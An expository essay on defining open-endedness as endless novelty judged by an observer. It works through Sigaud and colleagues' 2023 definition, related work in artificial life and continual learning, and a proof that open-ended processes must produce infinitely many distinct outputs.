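# Open-endedness as endless novelty to an observer, and why it requires infinitely many distinct outputs

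## Why researchers wanted a definition of open-endedness

Open-endedness is the property of a process that never stops producing new things. Researchers have used the word for more than half a century without agreeing on its meaning, and they apply it to biological evolution, computer simulations of evolution and machines that keep learning new skills. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) proposed a short definition in which an observer judges what is new. (A goal-conditioned agent is a learning program that receives a goal along with what it observes.) Such a definition has to distinguish, for example, a program that finished its work from a natural process that has not.

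The program belongs to a family called optimisers, which look for the best solution to a fixed problem. In a large example described in the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, a team took a table of the walking times between every pair of bars, about 3.4 billion entries, and looked for the quickest round trip through all of them. The quickest trip takes 15,386,177 seconds, a little over 178 days. According to a companion page, the University of Waterloo's *Slice of Jeju*, three independent runs of a search program had found tours of exactly this length by mid-December, and about two months later another computation proved that no shorter tour exists. Running the search program for longer could not improve the result.

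Evolution on Earth has no such end point. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, cite an estimate of about a trillion species of microbes alone, and most scientists assume that the mechanisms that produced them are still at work. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, compare evolution to a single run of one algorithm that has lasted several billion years and has so far produced photosynthesis, the flight of birds and human intelligence. They concede that "never" is a strong word to use about evolution ending, since nobody has observed the whole process.

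### Where the term came from

Teachers spoke of open-ended tasks long before computer scientists did. The earliest use of the term for intelligent machines that Sigaud and colleagues could find is in a 1969 paper by A. V. Reader. Reader argued that people can master an infinite range of tasks, so nobody can prove a machine intelligent by comparing it with a person task by task, because the comparison would never end. A machine could keep matching a person only if it were open-ended too, and for that it would have to learn.

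In the same year, the biologist Conrad Waddington asked what evolution needs to keep going. He answered that some mutations must "actually be able to rewrite the programmes", not just put new parameters into existing ones (quoted in Taylor, 2018, *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*).

The phrase "open-ended evolution" became an established term in artificial life, a field whose researchers try to reproduce living processes in software, hardware or chemistry. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) traces it to papers by Lindgren in 1991 and Thomas Ray in 1996. Ray had built Tierra, a simulated world in which the organisms are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. Tierra and its successor Avida produced a rich variety of organisms at first, but *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (Standish, 2003) reports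 that they "ultimately peter out".

Standish also measured complexity in one Tierra run of about six billion instructions, counting it as information, roughly the amount of code that cannot change without changing how the organism behaves. The run gave processor time in proportion to size, so longer programs were not at a disadvantage. The organisms grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but their complexity did not increase, because most of the added code had no effect on their behavior. Standish notes that the run was not especially long. The usual explanation for the lack of growth in complexity was that the organisms adapt quickly to a fairly simple environment and exhaust its possibilities.

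Other simulations disappointed in similar ways. Sigaud and colleagues describe most evolutionary algorithms of the period as converging to fixed points or cycles. At a fixed point, the population stops changing. In a cycle, it keeps changing but only revisits old forms, as when strategy A gives way to B, B to C, and C to A again. A test for continued change alone would pass a cycle, even though it produces nothing new after the first round. Artificial-life researchers took the problem seriously. By Standish's count, about six of the fourteen open problems they drew up at a conference around 2000 relate to it.

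Machine-learning researchers adopted the word in two senses. Some applied it to the environment. Jürgen Schmidhuber's PowerPlay (2013) invented new problems to challenge a learning program, and the POET algorithm (2019) generated ever harder environments while training agents to solve them. Others, following Juyang Weng and colleagues (2000), applied it to the agent, meaning a robot that develops somewhat as a child does and learns tasks its programmers did not know about when they wrote the program. By 2022 more than 200 machine-learning papers had used the term "open-ended learning", but Sigaud and colleagues found only one work, by Stéphane Doncieux and colleagues in 2018, that tried to define it explicitly.

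Companies have since used the word in announcements. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* (May 2026) quotes Recursive's plan to reach superintelligence through "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". Two months later, in Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*, Recursive described its work as "an open-ended process of automated scientific discovery". A reader cannot tell from either phrase what would show that the algorithms are not open-ended.

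### The complaint about bundled definitions

Sigaud and colleagues objected that earlier accounts try to tie open-ended learning to "a large conjunction of properties". These include autonomy, meaning that the agent develops without a person directing it; intrinsic motivation, a drive to explore that needs no outside reward; and state abstraction, the ability to ignore whatever in a situation does not matter for the task. When an account combines all of these, it is hard to tell which of them makes a system open-ended and which merely tend to accompany open-endedness.

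Sigaud and colleagues' main example is the 2018 account by Doncieux and colleagues. In that account, an open-ended learner builds a new description of each task it meets, with its own set of relevant states and actions. This may well be useful for a robot, but, as Sigaud and colleagues reply, it is not at all obvious that a learner must do this to keep learning new things.

Artificial life researchers proposed their own definitions and conditions. Mark Bedau's 1998 definition, which Soros and colleagues reprint alongside several rivals, requires new kinds of adaptive responses to new kinds of adaptive challenges. Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues' 2008 definition requires the possibility of an indefinite increase in complexity. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes and colleagues, 2024) summarises four necessary conditions that Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley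 gave in 2014. Individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they reproduce, their evolution must create new ways of meeting it, they must make their own decisions about how to interact with the world, and the way the system encodes them must not limit how complex they can become.

These conditions are possible causes of endless novelty. Researchers also need a definition of endless novelty itself, so that they can check whether the proposed causes produce it. Participants at a 2015 workshop in York reached much the same view. Taylor, Bedau and colleagues (2016), in *Open-Ended Evolution*, report that one of the workshop's two main conclusions was that researchers should distinguish the observable hallmarks of an open-ended system from the mechanisms that might explain them.

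Growing complexity best shows the harm in including other properties in the definition of open-ended evolution. Standish observed that most people equate the two, although on the face of it they are different things. Alastair Channon, who built the simulated world Geb, argued at York that if open-ended evolution includes rising complexity by definition, nobody can ask whether open-ended evolution causes complexity to rise, which is one of the more interesting questions in the field.

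The basic idea was already in the older literature. Tim Taylor wrote in 1999 of a system whose components keep evolving new forms "rather than grinding to a halt", and Standish reduced the issue to when an evolutionary system will "continue to produce novel forms". Neither formula specifies who decides that a form is novel, and the artificial world Geb shows why this matters. Geb passed the highest bar of a statistical test for open-endedness that Bedau had introduced in 1992. Yet Stanley and colleagues recall that people watching such worlds saw little obviously exciting beyond creatures learning to chase each other or grow faster. The test in effect served as one observer and the people watching as another, and the two gave conflicting results.

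A minimal definition can include uninteresting systems, and Channon's talk at York also gave an example of this. If strings of zeros and ones evolve in a world that favours longer strings, new adaptations will keep appearing for as long as the strings can grow, but the process would be dull to watch. Sigaud and colleagues accept this limitation. They offer their definition as an elementary property, to which researchers can add others when they want to describe something as rich as a child's development. Starting with the elementary property seems better, because critics can then remove any explicitly added property and see what changes.

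Not everyone thinks open-endedness has a single core. The other main conclusion from York was that there are several kinds of open-ended evolution. Packard and colleagues later sorted them into four, but did not agree among themselves on the best way to do so. The disagreement continued after the 2023 proposal by Sigaud and colleagues. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports "no full consensus" on open-ended evolution. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) know of the 2023 proposal, but write in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that the field has "no coherent definition of open-endedness".

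### Process, token and observer

Sigaud and colleagues build their definition from three simple notions. A process is anything that generates items over time, such as a bakery. The items, in this case loaves, are called tokens. The same token may appear more than once, so a bakery that makes an identical rye loaf every morning for a year has produced 365 loaves but only one distinct token. A process may also produce several tokens at once, and a token can be anything. In evolution, the tokens are organisms with their particular bodies and behaviour; for a learning program, they might be goals or strategies.

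An observer compares a token with the earlier ones and says whether it is new. Two observers can disagree about the same token. The bakery's oldest customer may see nothing new in a rye loaf with slightly more caraway, while a rival baker calls it a new bread. The definition does not specify which of them is right. Stanley and colleagues make a related point that bicycle gears for climbing hills look like an innovation only in a world that has hills, and only to people who want to climb them.

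The observer need not be a person. It can be a program with some measure of novelty built in, and many recent programs of this sort rely on two tools from machine learning. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and that can answer questions and write by making such predictions one after another. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents a text or an image, so that similar items get similar lists and lie close together. With embeddings, a program can measure how far a new story or picture lies from every earlier one and call it new if the distance is large enough. (Engineers also use "token" for the small units of text that a language model reads and writes. "Word piece" is a safer name for those, since they have nothing to do with the tokens of a process.)

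### A later time for every time

The definition depends on a phrase that mathematicians often use and that is easy to misread, "for every time there is a later time at which something happens." It means that there is no last occasion on which the thing happens. Suppose a sceptic names any date, and a defender has to answer with a later date on which the thing happens. The phrase is true if the defender always has an answer. If there were a last occasion, the sceptic could name its date and the defender would have no answer.

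The phrase doesn't specify how often new breads must appear. Suppose the bakery brings out a new bread on day 1, day 10, day 100, day 1,000 and so on, with each wait ten times as long as the one before. The phrase still holds, even though the customer will die during one of the waits. It also doesn't require something new at every moment after some point, which would be a far stronger demand. The order of the words matters too. "For every date there is a later new bread" allows a different bread for each date, whereas "There is a new bread later than every date" requires a single bread that comes after all dates, which is impossible.

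Endless novelty also suggests infinity, and ordinary speech confuses three things here. One is a very large but finite number. The number of possible round trips through those 81,998 bars, for example, has more than 367,000 digits. A program that listed the trips one by one would still be running long after the sun had died, but it would eventually finish.

A count that grows without bound eventually passes any number you name, although it is finite on any particular day. If a bakery adds one new kind of bread a year forever, it will have offered ten kinds after ten years and a million after a million years. An infinite set is a collection whose size no finite number gives, such as the set of all whole numbers. The bakery will never have baked infinitely many kinds of bread by any date, but the set of all the kinds it will ever bake is infinite.

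The count must also be for a single bakery. Suppose that on an endless street, the first shop makes one kind of bread and closes, the second makes two and closes, and so on. Every shop eventually stops, even though there is no upper limit on how many kinds a shop on that street can make.

In artificial life research, Taylor follows Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues in distinguishing theoretical open-endedness, which never ends even in principle, from effective open-endedness, in which the possibilities may be finite but are too many for any process to visit them all within the lifetime of the universe. Taylor is interested in the effective kind, and the 2025 paper on Boolean networks calls biological evolution "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales. Sigaud and colleagues define open-endedness over an infinite stretch of time, so their definition is of the theoretical kind.

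## The definition: novelty judged by an observer

Sigaud and colleagues say an observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time t, there is a later time t′ at which the process produces a token that is "new according to this observer's perspective".

### What the wording permits

A token can be anything, so anyone applying the definition must first decide what to count. Suppose a robot arm practises the same three goals for ever, such as opening a drawer, but never moves in exactly the same way twice. An observer who can tell its movements apart will always find new tokens if the tokens are movements, but none after the third if they are goals. For a learning program, Sigaud and colleagues also suggest counting its policies (rules for choosing actions) or even the whole problems it has to solve. Two researchers with the same standard of novelty can therefore disagree about whether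 a robot is open-ended if they count different tokens.

A novelty event is a moment at which the observer judges at least one token to be new. The definition counts moments instead of tokens because a process may produce several tokens at once. If a thousand organisms hatch together and forty of them are new to the observer, that moment is one novelty event, just as it would be if only one were new.

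The waits between novelty events may be of any length, so a process fails to be open-ended for an observer only if it reaches a point after which the observer never sees anything new. A process that produces a million new tokens in a day and then only repeats itself is not open-ended.

Sigaud and colleagues call a human observer a "non-transparent subjective evaluator", in contrast to an explicit algorithm. Anyone who doubts an algorithm's verdict can read its code and run it again on the same tokens. But a person may call a picture new without being able to explain why, and may answer differently when asked again. The definition treats both kinds of observer alike because it uses only their verdicts.

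### An observer as a function

A single mathematical form covers both kinds. An observer is a function O that takes the list of earlier tokens and the present token and returns yes or no:

O(earlier tokens, present token) = yes or no

Suppose a process produces tokens x₁, x₂, x₃, … one at a time. A novelty event occurs at step n if O((x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), xₙ) = yes. The process is open-ended for O if, for every n, a novelty event occurs at some step m > n. If a process produces several tokens at once, the observer compares each with the tokens from earlier moments, and one yes is enough for a novelty event.

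The list holds all the earlier tokens in order, including repeats, but an observer may ignore most of it. For example, a forgetful observer might look only at the last hundred tokens.

A person whose judgments vary with mood can still be treated as a function. In a single run of a process, the list of earlier tokens grows at every step, so the function never receives the same input twice, and any series of yeses and noes fits some function. Treating the observer as a function only restricts their verdicts across separate runs. If two runs have produced exactly the same tokens so far, the observer has to give the same verdict in both.

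With a human observer, the function also has to cover tokens that the person will never see. If we call a bakery open-ended for its oldest customer, we are making a claim about what that customer would say about breads it will bake a thousand years from now.

### One counter, three observers

Even a process as simple as a counter that produces the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on without end can be open-ended to one observer and not to another.

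The exact-match observer has a perfect memory and calls a token new if it differs from every earlier one. A second observer notices only whether a number is odd or even, and calls it new if no earlier number was of the same kind. A third notices only how many digits a number has, and calls it new if no earlier number had the same number of digits. Their verdicts on some of the numbers are below.

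| Number | Exact-match observer | Odd-or-even observer | Digit-count observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | new | new | new |
| 2 | new | new | not new |
| 3 | new | not new | not new |
| 10 | new | not new | new |
| 11 | new | not new | not new |
| 100 | new | not new | new |

For the exact-match observer, every number is a novelty event, so the counter is open-ended. The odd-or-even observer sees novelty only at 1 and 2, so for this observer the counter is not open-ended, even though it never stops or repeats a number.

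The digit-count observer sees novelty at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. When the counter reaches a number n, this observer has seen as many novelty events as n has digits, so it has seen only seven at a million. If the counter produces one number per second, the tenth novelty event comes after almost 32 years and the eleventh after about 317. The counter is still open-ended for this observer, because there is always a longer number to come. Sigaud and colleagues accept this kind of slowness. To test a learning agent, they suggest plotting the number of different goals it has met against time. They count the agent as open-ended if the curve keeps growing rather than levelling off at a constant, even if it grows only logarithmically, as the digit-count observer's total does.

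The odd-or-even observer and the digit-count observer are hard to tell apart, even from a long record of their judgments. Neither sees anything new between 1,000,001 and 9,999,999, so someone who had only their judgments from that stretch could not tell which of them would see something new again.

Sigaud and colleagues treat counting as a trivial case that satisfies only "naive observers", and later definitions exclude it by requiring more than novelty. The counter is still useful here because all three observers agree on which numbers it produces and differ only in their standards of novelty.

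### Change without novelty: the comparison with continual learning

A few months before Sigaud and colleagues' paper, a group at Google DeepMind published *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023). In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The group calls a problem continual if the best agents for it never stop learning.

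The exact definition of "never stop learning" starts from a set of base behaviours, called a basis, and describes an agent as something that switches among them in response to what happens to it. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) restates the idea simply by saying that an agent stops learning if it eventually adopts one of the base behaviours permanently. A continual learner never does so, which means that whatever has happened so far, and whichever base behaviour you pick, the agent may later act differently from it.

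Like the definition of open-endedness, Abel and colleagues' definition requires that, after any given time, something happens again. But here it is a change of behaviour, which can be a return to an old behaviour. An agent that switches back and forth between A and B forever is a continual learner relative to the basis of A and B, even though it does nothing new after the first switch. This is Sigaud and colleagues' first objection.

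An example from Abel and colleagues shows how this can happen. An agent moves around a grid that has ten versions, each with different walls, different rewards and a different best policy. At every step the version has a one in a thousand chance of changing, and the agent doesn't see which version it is in. The researchers compared two agents that estimate how good each move is. One kept revising its estimates at a constant rate, while the other made smaller and smaller revisions until it had in effect stopped. Over 250 runs, the agent that kept learning earned more reward on average, because any fixed policy becomes a bad one when the version changes.

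The base behaviours in this example are policies that usually make the move with the highest estimate and otherwise move at random. The grid has finitely many squares and the agent has finitely many moves, so there are finitely many such policies. If the tokens are these policies, the exact-match observer must eventually see the last new one, even though the agent keeps switching among them forever. The best agents are continual learners but not open-ended.

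Sigaud and colleagues' second objection is less convincing. They say that if an environment keeps returning to the same configurations, the best agent could learn a solution for each and then stop learning, unless it forgets. Whether such an agent has stopped depends on the basis. It keeps switching forever relative to a basis of simple policies, each suited to one version of the grid, but it has settled relative to a basis that includes its complete strategy ("work out which version this is, then use the solution for it"). Abel and colleagues themselves prove that, apart from one special case, changing the basis can turn a continual problem into one that is not continual.

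Sigaud and colleagues also argue that an agent with endlessly new goals has to keep learning, and that their definition therefore removes the need for the earlier one. This does not always follow. Suppose the goals are to count to 1, to 2, to 3 and so on. Each goal is new to the exact-match observer, but a single fixed counting routine achieves all of them, and an agent that has this routine has nothing left to learn. Endless novelty in the goals and endless change in the agent can each occur without the other.

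### Novelty relative to a model

Researchers in artificial life had tied novelty to an observer long before 2023. Around 1990, Peter Cariani described what he called emergence relative to a model. An observer has a model that predicts a system's behaviour. If the system begins to behave in ways the model cannot account for, and the observer has to change the model to keep predicting, something has emerged relative to that model. An observer with a better model might have expected the same behaviour.

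Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, turned this idea into a classification. They distinguish a model, which describes the types of things in a system and how they behave, from a metamodel, the stock of concepts modellers use to build it, which they compare to the key of a map. They sort novelties by how much the modellers have to revise.

- Variation requires no revision. A finch's beak gets larger, or a whole number x changes from 4 to 5.
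- Innovation requires a change to the model but no new concepts. A new species appears in an ecosystem, or x takes the value 0.5 although the model allowed only whole numbers.
- Emergence requires a new concept and so a change to the metamodel. An example is the first time that single-celled organisms combine into a multicellular one.

Banzhaf and colleagues count only innovation and emergence as open-ended. They exclude variation, which they argue is the normal condition of anything that changes. For example, a car goes through many events on the road, but none of them changes the number or kind of its parts.

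By this standard the counter is not open-ended, at least if the model allows every whole number, since Banzhaf and colleagues use going from 4 to 5 as an example of mere variation. But if a modeller allows only one-digit numbers, the number 10 forces a change to the model. If the modeller then allows up to two digits, 100 forces another change. If the modeller keeps adding one digit at a time, the model changes exactly when the digit-count observer sees something new, except at the first number. More generally, anyone who revises a model by a fixed procedure is an observer in Sigaud and colleagues' sense, one who answers yes when a token forces a revision. Banzhaf and colleagues' account is therefore a special case of the later definition, and it adds a reason for each yes.

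The classification can depend on small choices by the modeller. For example, Banzhaf and colleagues class an extinction as variation if the modeller keeps the species in the model with a population of zero, but as an innovation if the modeller deletes the species from the model.

Taylor adopted the three kinds of novelty in 2019 under other names (exploratory, expansive and transformational) but disagreed with Banzhaf and colleagues on two points. They compare each novelty with the current model, so a new concept counts as emergence only once, while Taylor compares it with the model that researchers had at the start. If that model contained no flying animals, the first flying insects, birds and bats would each be a transformational novelty for Taylor, but only the insects, which came first, would be for Banzhaf and colleagues. Taylor counts all three because each opens up new possibilities.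 Taylor also counts endless variation as open-ended, provided that the new forms are adaptive, because the space of forms within a single model can be too large for evolution to exhaust.

Soros and colleagues point out that Taylor links the first of these disagreements to a distinction by Margaret Boden, a philosopher of creativity, between ideas that are new to an individual and ideas that are new in history. Boden's distinction concerns the list of earlier tokens in the function O. A pupil who rediscovers a theorem has produced something new compared with the pupil's own earlier ideas, but not with everybody's.

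Susan Stepney, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, returned to the classification in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025). The 2025 paper calls the third kind of novelty "transformation" instead of "emergence", and uses the three levels to explain why living things are hard to model. Organisms and societies change their own rules, but ordinary calculus provides no way to add a new equation to a set while solving it, and most programming languages prevent a program from rewriting itself as it runs. Such a model can show endless variation, but a person has to step in to make any larger change. The paper therefore suggests modelling life in languages that allow a model to modify itself.

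They use Nomic, a game invented by the philosopher Peter Suber, to illustrate the difficulty. In Nomic, changing the rules is a move. At the start, the first player to reach 100 points wins, but the players can change that rule too. Suber observed that a program to track the rules would need continual changes to keep up with the game. A list of legal moves written before the first turn would soon be out of date.

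*A Matter of Time* (2026) uses a related test of whether novelty keeps exceeding what a fixed, finite description can generate. A counter fails because "start at 1 and keep adding 1" describes everything it will ever produce. The paper treats a pass as evidence that novelty persists, but not, by itself, as evidence of agency.

Sigaud and colleagues can express part of this by choosing a different token. They describe one process that keeps generating new spaces of goals and another that generates goals within each space. A robot might go from reaching for different points on a table to stacking objects, and then to making sounds. If each token is a space of goals, reaching for a new point on the table does not produce a new token. Sigaud and colleagues concede that even a series of new spaces can be trivial, so larger tokens still require a demanding observer.

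### Is the definition merely subjective?

The exact-match observer and the odd-or-even observer can disagree about whether a counter is open-ended, so the term may seem to describe only the person using it. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes and colleagues consider the worry that nobody can make objective claims about whether a system is open-ended, citing a 2016 workshop talk by Kenneth Stanley and Lisa Soros on the role of subjectivity in evaluating open-endedness. The worry also applies to the definition Hughes and colleagues give, which depends on an observer. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts that definition while noting that it "introduces subjectivity".

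Hughes and colleagues reply that the claim becomes objective once the observer is fixed. Researchers can then prove theorems about it and run experiments. This seems right. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not to people, so "chocolate is poisonous" is incomplete until someone specifies the species. Once they do, the claim is true or false whatever anyone thinks. Similarly, "the counter is open-ended" is incomplete until someone specifies the observer. It is true for the digit-count observer and false for the odd-or-even observer.

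The reply works only if people choose the observer in advance. Any series of verdicts fits some function, so someone who has already seen the tokens can always construct an observer who approves of them. Hughes and colleagues include a similar safeguard. Their observer predicts what a system will produce, and they require the measure of error to be fixed without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, they note, an observer could throw away the system's output, invent a more interesting series and judge that. They compare such an observer to a research student who assesses a stack of papers without reading them.

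An observer chosen in advance must still be chosen somehow, and Abel and colleagues face the same problem with their basis. They conjecture that any definition of continual learning must rest on some arbitrarily chosen reference object, but add that in practice the choice is much less free than it looks, because designers can build only certain kinds of agent with the memory and computing power they have. Practical needs also narrow the choice of observer. A company that wants new medicines has good reason to prefer a chemist to the exact-match observer, who would count every reordering of the same list of molecules as a new list.

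An objective claim may also be impossible to settle. For any computer program P, we can build a counter that runs P one step at a time. The counter goes up by 1 after each step until P finishes, then repeats its last number for ever. For the exact-match observer, this counter is open-ended if and only if P never finishes. Alan Turing showed that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will finish, so none can tell, for every such counter, whether it is open-ended. Similarly, Abel and colleagues prove that, under their own definition, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an agent ever settles on a base behaviour.

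Hughes and colleagues leave open whether all "reasonable" observers would agree about which systems are open-ended, but many observers in their own examples disagree. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play Go by playing against itself, and human experts found its later strategies novel. An oracle that already knew how to play Go perfectly, and judged each strategy by how well it did against perfect play, would never find one novel, and neither the oracle nor the experts would be mistaken.

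They suggest that observers might agree if their predictions came to resemble Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can run it exactly, so real observers could only approximate it. A Solomonoff predictor watching the counter would soon become almost certain of each next number, so its numbers would no longer be novel to that observer under Hughes and colleagues' definition, which counts only what is hard to predict. The exact-match observer would still call every number new, and the suggestion gives no reason to call that observer unreasonable unless one already accepts that novelty means unpredictability.

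## Why endless novelty requires infinitely many distinct tokens

A process that is open-ended for some observer must produce infinitely many distinct tokens. Sigaud and colleagues prove this just after their definition of open-endedness. The proof works for the observers they seem to have in mind, but it relies on an assumption that is not in the definition.

### The proof

Let D(t) be the number of distinct tokens a process has produced by time t, so repeats do not raise D. The proof has four steps.

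1. Pick any time t. Since the process is open-ended for the observer, there is a later time t′ at which it produces a token that the observer calls new.
2. This token differs from every token produced up to time t, so D(t′) ≥ D(t) + 1.
3. Start again from t′ and repeat the argument. After N rounds, D has risen by at least N.
4. N can be any whole number, so D eventually passes every bound.

If the process had only M distinct tokens in total, D could never exceed M. The total must therefore be infinite, although D may be finite at every moment.

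All of this is in the paper except the reason given in step 2. Sigaud and colleagues write that the inequality holds "by definition".

They do not give a version for a finite stretch of time, but the same reasoning shows that k novelty events require at least k distinct tokens. Each event includes a token that has not appeared before, so choosing one such token from each event gives k different tokens. A process with only m distinct tokens can therefore have at most m novelty events. For example, a bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 settings, so a person who turns the dials forever can produce at most 10,000 novelty events.

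The finite version holds for novelty events but not for individual verdicts. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of open-endedness in ecologies of language models, uses a language model to score how new each artifact is. The model is instructed to compare each artifact with all those from earlier time steps, but to judge artifacts from the same time step independently. If ten copies of one poem appear in the same step, all ten may get a high score, which would make ten favourable verdicts but only one novelty event and one distinct token.

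### The difference premise

Step 2 assumes that whatever an observer calls new differs from every earlier token. This is the difference premise. For an observer written as a function O, it means that

if xₙ is identical to one of x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, then O((x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), xₙ) = no.

The definition requires only that a token be new from the observer's perspective, and it puts no limits on that perspective. The paper comes closest to the premise in an informal remark before the definition, that some observers will call a token new if it is "different enough from all previous tokens". This remark does not exclude observers who judge novelty differently.

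The proof fails without the premise. If a process repeats A, B, C forever, and an observer remembers only the last two tokens and calls a token new if it is neither of them, then every token is new to that observer even though only three are distinct.

| Step | Token | What the observer remembers | Verdict | Distinct tokens so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | new | 1 |
| 2 | B | A | new | 2 |
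| 3 | C | A, B | new | 3 |
| 4 | A | B, C | new | 3 |
| 5 | B | C, A | new | 3 |
| 6 | C | A, B | new | 3 |

This observer judges the output new at every step, so the process is open-ended for this observer, but it never produces more than three distinct tokens. The proof fails at step 4 of the table, where a novelty event occurs and D stays at 3. An observer who remembered the last three tokens would detect the repetition in this cycle but not in a cycle of four distinct tokens.

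Counting two tokens as distinct whenever the observer finds them so would save the proof but make the theorem trivial. Sigaud and colleagues use similar wording when they write that a learning problem cannot be open-ended if its set of distinct goals "for the observer" is finite. But the forgetful observer takes every A for something it has not met before, so each A would count as another distinct token, and the theorem would mean only that endless novelty events are endless. If we are to learn anything about the process from the theorem, identical tokens must count as one token, whatever the observer remembers.

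### Forgetful observers in practice

Some programs forget in this way. Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the candidates whose behaviour differs most from earlier behaviour, rather than those closest to a goal. It stores earlier behaviours in an archive, and programmers have to limit the archive's size because searching a large one takes too long.

Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021), in *BR-NS*, tested archives of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 behaviours on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. They took the behaviours of one generation and recomputed their novelty scores in later generations. The scores fell at first, as they should for behaviours already seen, then rose again, in some cases above their starting level. Larger archives seemed to reduce the effect, though the researchers ran each experiment only three times. The scores did not recover in a simpler maze, where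 each behaviour was described by two numbers and the archive could hold 10,000 behaviours. The rising scores show that the observer forgets. They don't by themselves show that the search returned to old behaviours, though a search that rewards forgotten behaviours risks doing so.

The difference premise restricts only the observer. A process may return to A any number of times, provided the observer does not call A new again. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) argue in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* that returning to old areas is often desirable, and that an archive can make it easier.

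An observer with a perfect memory can still violate the difference premise by comparing tokens with the wrong list. Materials scientists use generative models to propose new crystals, and *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling* (Negishi, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard scores for the results. A crystal is "novel" if it matches nothing in the model's training data, and "unique" if it matches no earlier crystal in the same batch. Suppose a model repeatedly proposes the same crystal, absent from its training data, in one batch. Every copy is novel because the training data don't change, but only the first is unique, so only the uniqueness score satisfies the difference premise.

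### A weaker premise that is still enough

The same problem arises in the theory of language generation. In a task that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024, an algorithm sees the strings of an unknown language one after another. From some point on, it must always output a string from the language that it has not yet been shown. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) assumes that every language is infinite, since the task would make no sense in a finite language, where the unseen strings would run out.

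As *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) points out, the algorithm can give the same answer many times, as long as that string has not yet appeared in the list it is shown. It cannot repeat the string forever, because the list eventually includes every string in the language. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025) also considers a version in which the algorithm is shown nothing. The algorithm could then repeat one correct string forever, so that paper requires every output to be unique.

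The version with a list suggests a weaker premise, which is that the observer calls each token new only finitely many times. This is enough for the theorem. If a process had finitely many distinct tokens, and each counted as new only finitely often, the novelty events would run out. The same argument gives a result that needs no premise about the observer at all:

*An open-ended process either produces infinitely many distinct tokens or produces at least one token that the observer calls new infinitely often.*

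Sigaud and colleagues do not state this result, but it shows what their theorem requires. The difference premise rules out the second possibility, which the A, B, C cycle illustrates.

The weaker premise also covers a common kind of observer that violates the original premise. Novelty search usually scores a token by its average distance from its k nearest neighbours among the earlier tokens. Suppose k is 3 and the earlier tokens are 0, 5 and 10. A second 0 is at distances 0, 5 and 10 from them, so it scores 5. A 7, which has never appeared, is at distances 7, 2 and 3, so it scores only 4. An observer who counts any token scoring above 4.5 as new would accept the repeated 0 and reject the 7.

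But if the observer keeps a record of everything it has called new, each token can count as new at most k times, because once k copies are on record, the next copy scores zero. In Salehi and colleagues' simpler maze, k was 15. At that value, 1,500 novelty events would require at least 100 distinct tokens instead of 1,500, and endless novelty would still require infinitely many.

### Drifting standards and changing contexts

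An observer that forgets nothing can still change how it judges novelty. Suppose trousers alternate between wide and narrow every ten years, and a fashion editor calls each return new. The editor remembers the last wide trousers but no longer judges by the standards of that time, so novelty events continue forever with only two distinct tokens.

Drift doesn't affect the proof if it never turns an old token into a new one. Some novelty searches include drift by design. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) describes a search that adds a behaviour to its archive only if the behaviour's novelty score exceeds a minimum. The search raises this minimum by 20% if more than ten behaviours are added during a set interval, and lowers it by 5% if none are. The minimum always stays above zero, so a token with k copies on record, which scores zero, still fails.

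Observers also have a good reason to change their standards. *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (2024) argues that an open-ended system will eventually move outside the current model of its behaviour, and so outside any measure based on that model. An observer who never revised the measure might then miss what was new. Requiring fixed standards would therefore be a mistake, and the theorem holds without them.

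A different difficulty arises when an observer's judgment depends on context. Suppose a museum moves one painting to a new room every month, and a critic who judges the painting together with its surroundings calls each hanging new. If the token is the painting, the critic violates the difference premise. If the token is the whole hanging, the critic may satisfy the premise, but the theorem then implies only that there are infinitely many hangings, not how many paintings there are.

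In the extreme case, the context includes the date. Abramsky and colleagues contrast a cycle that only repeats over time, which they picture as a helix, with a growing spiral, and they count only the spiral as open-ended. But an observer who includes the date in the token will find the helix endlessly new, because each Monday has a new date.

A limited context does not cause this problem. Suppose an observer with a perfect memory judges each token of the A, B, C cycle together with the two tokens before it. The first five combinations are new: A with nothing before it, B with only A before it, C after A and B, A after B and C, and B after C and A. The sixth is C after A and B again, and nothing is new from then on. In general, if there are only finitely many possible contexts, infinitely many combinations of token and context require infinitely many distinct tokens.

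### The converse fails

The converse of the theorem is false for many observers, including some who satisfy the difference premise. For these observers, a process can have infinitely many distinct tokens and still not be open-ended.

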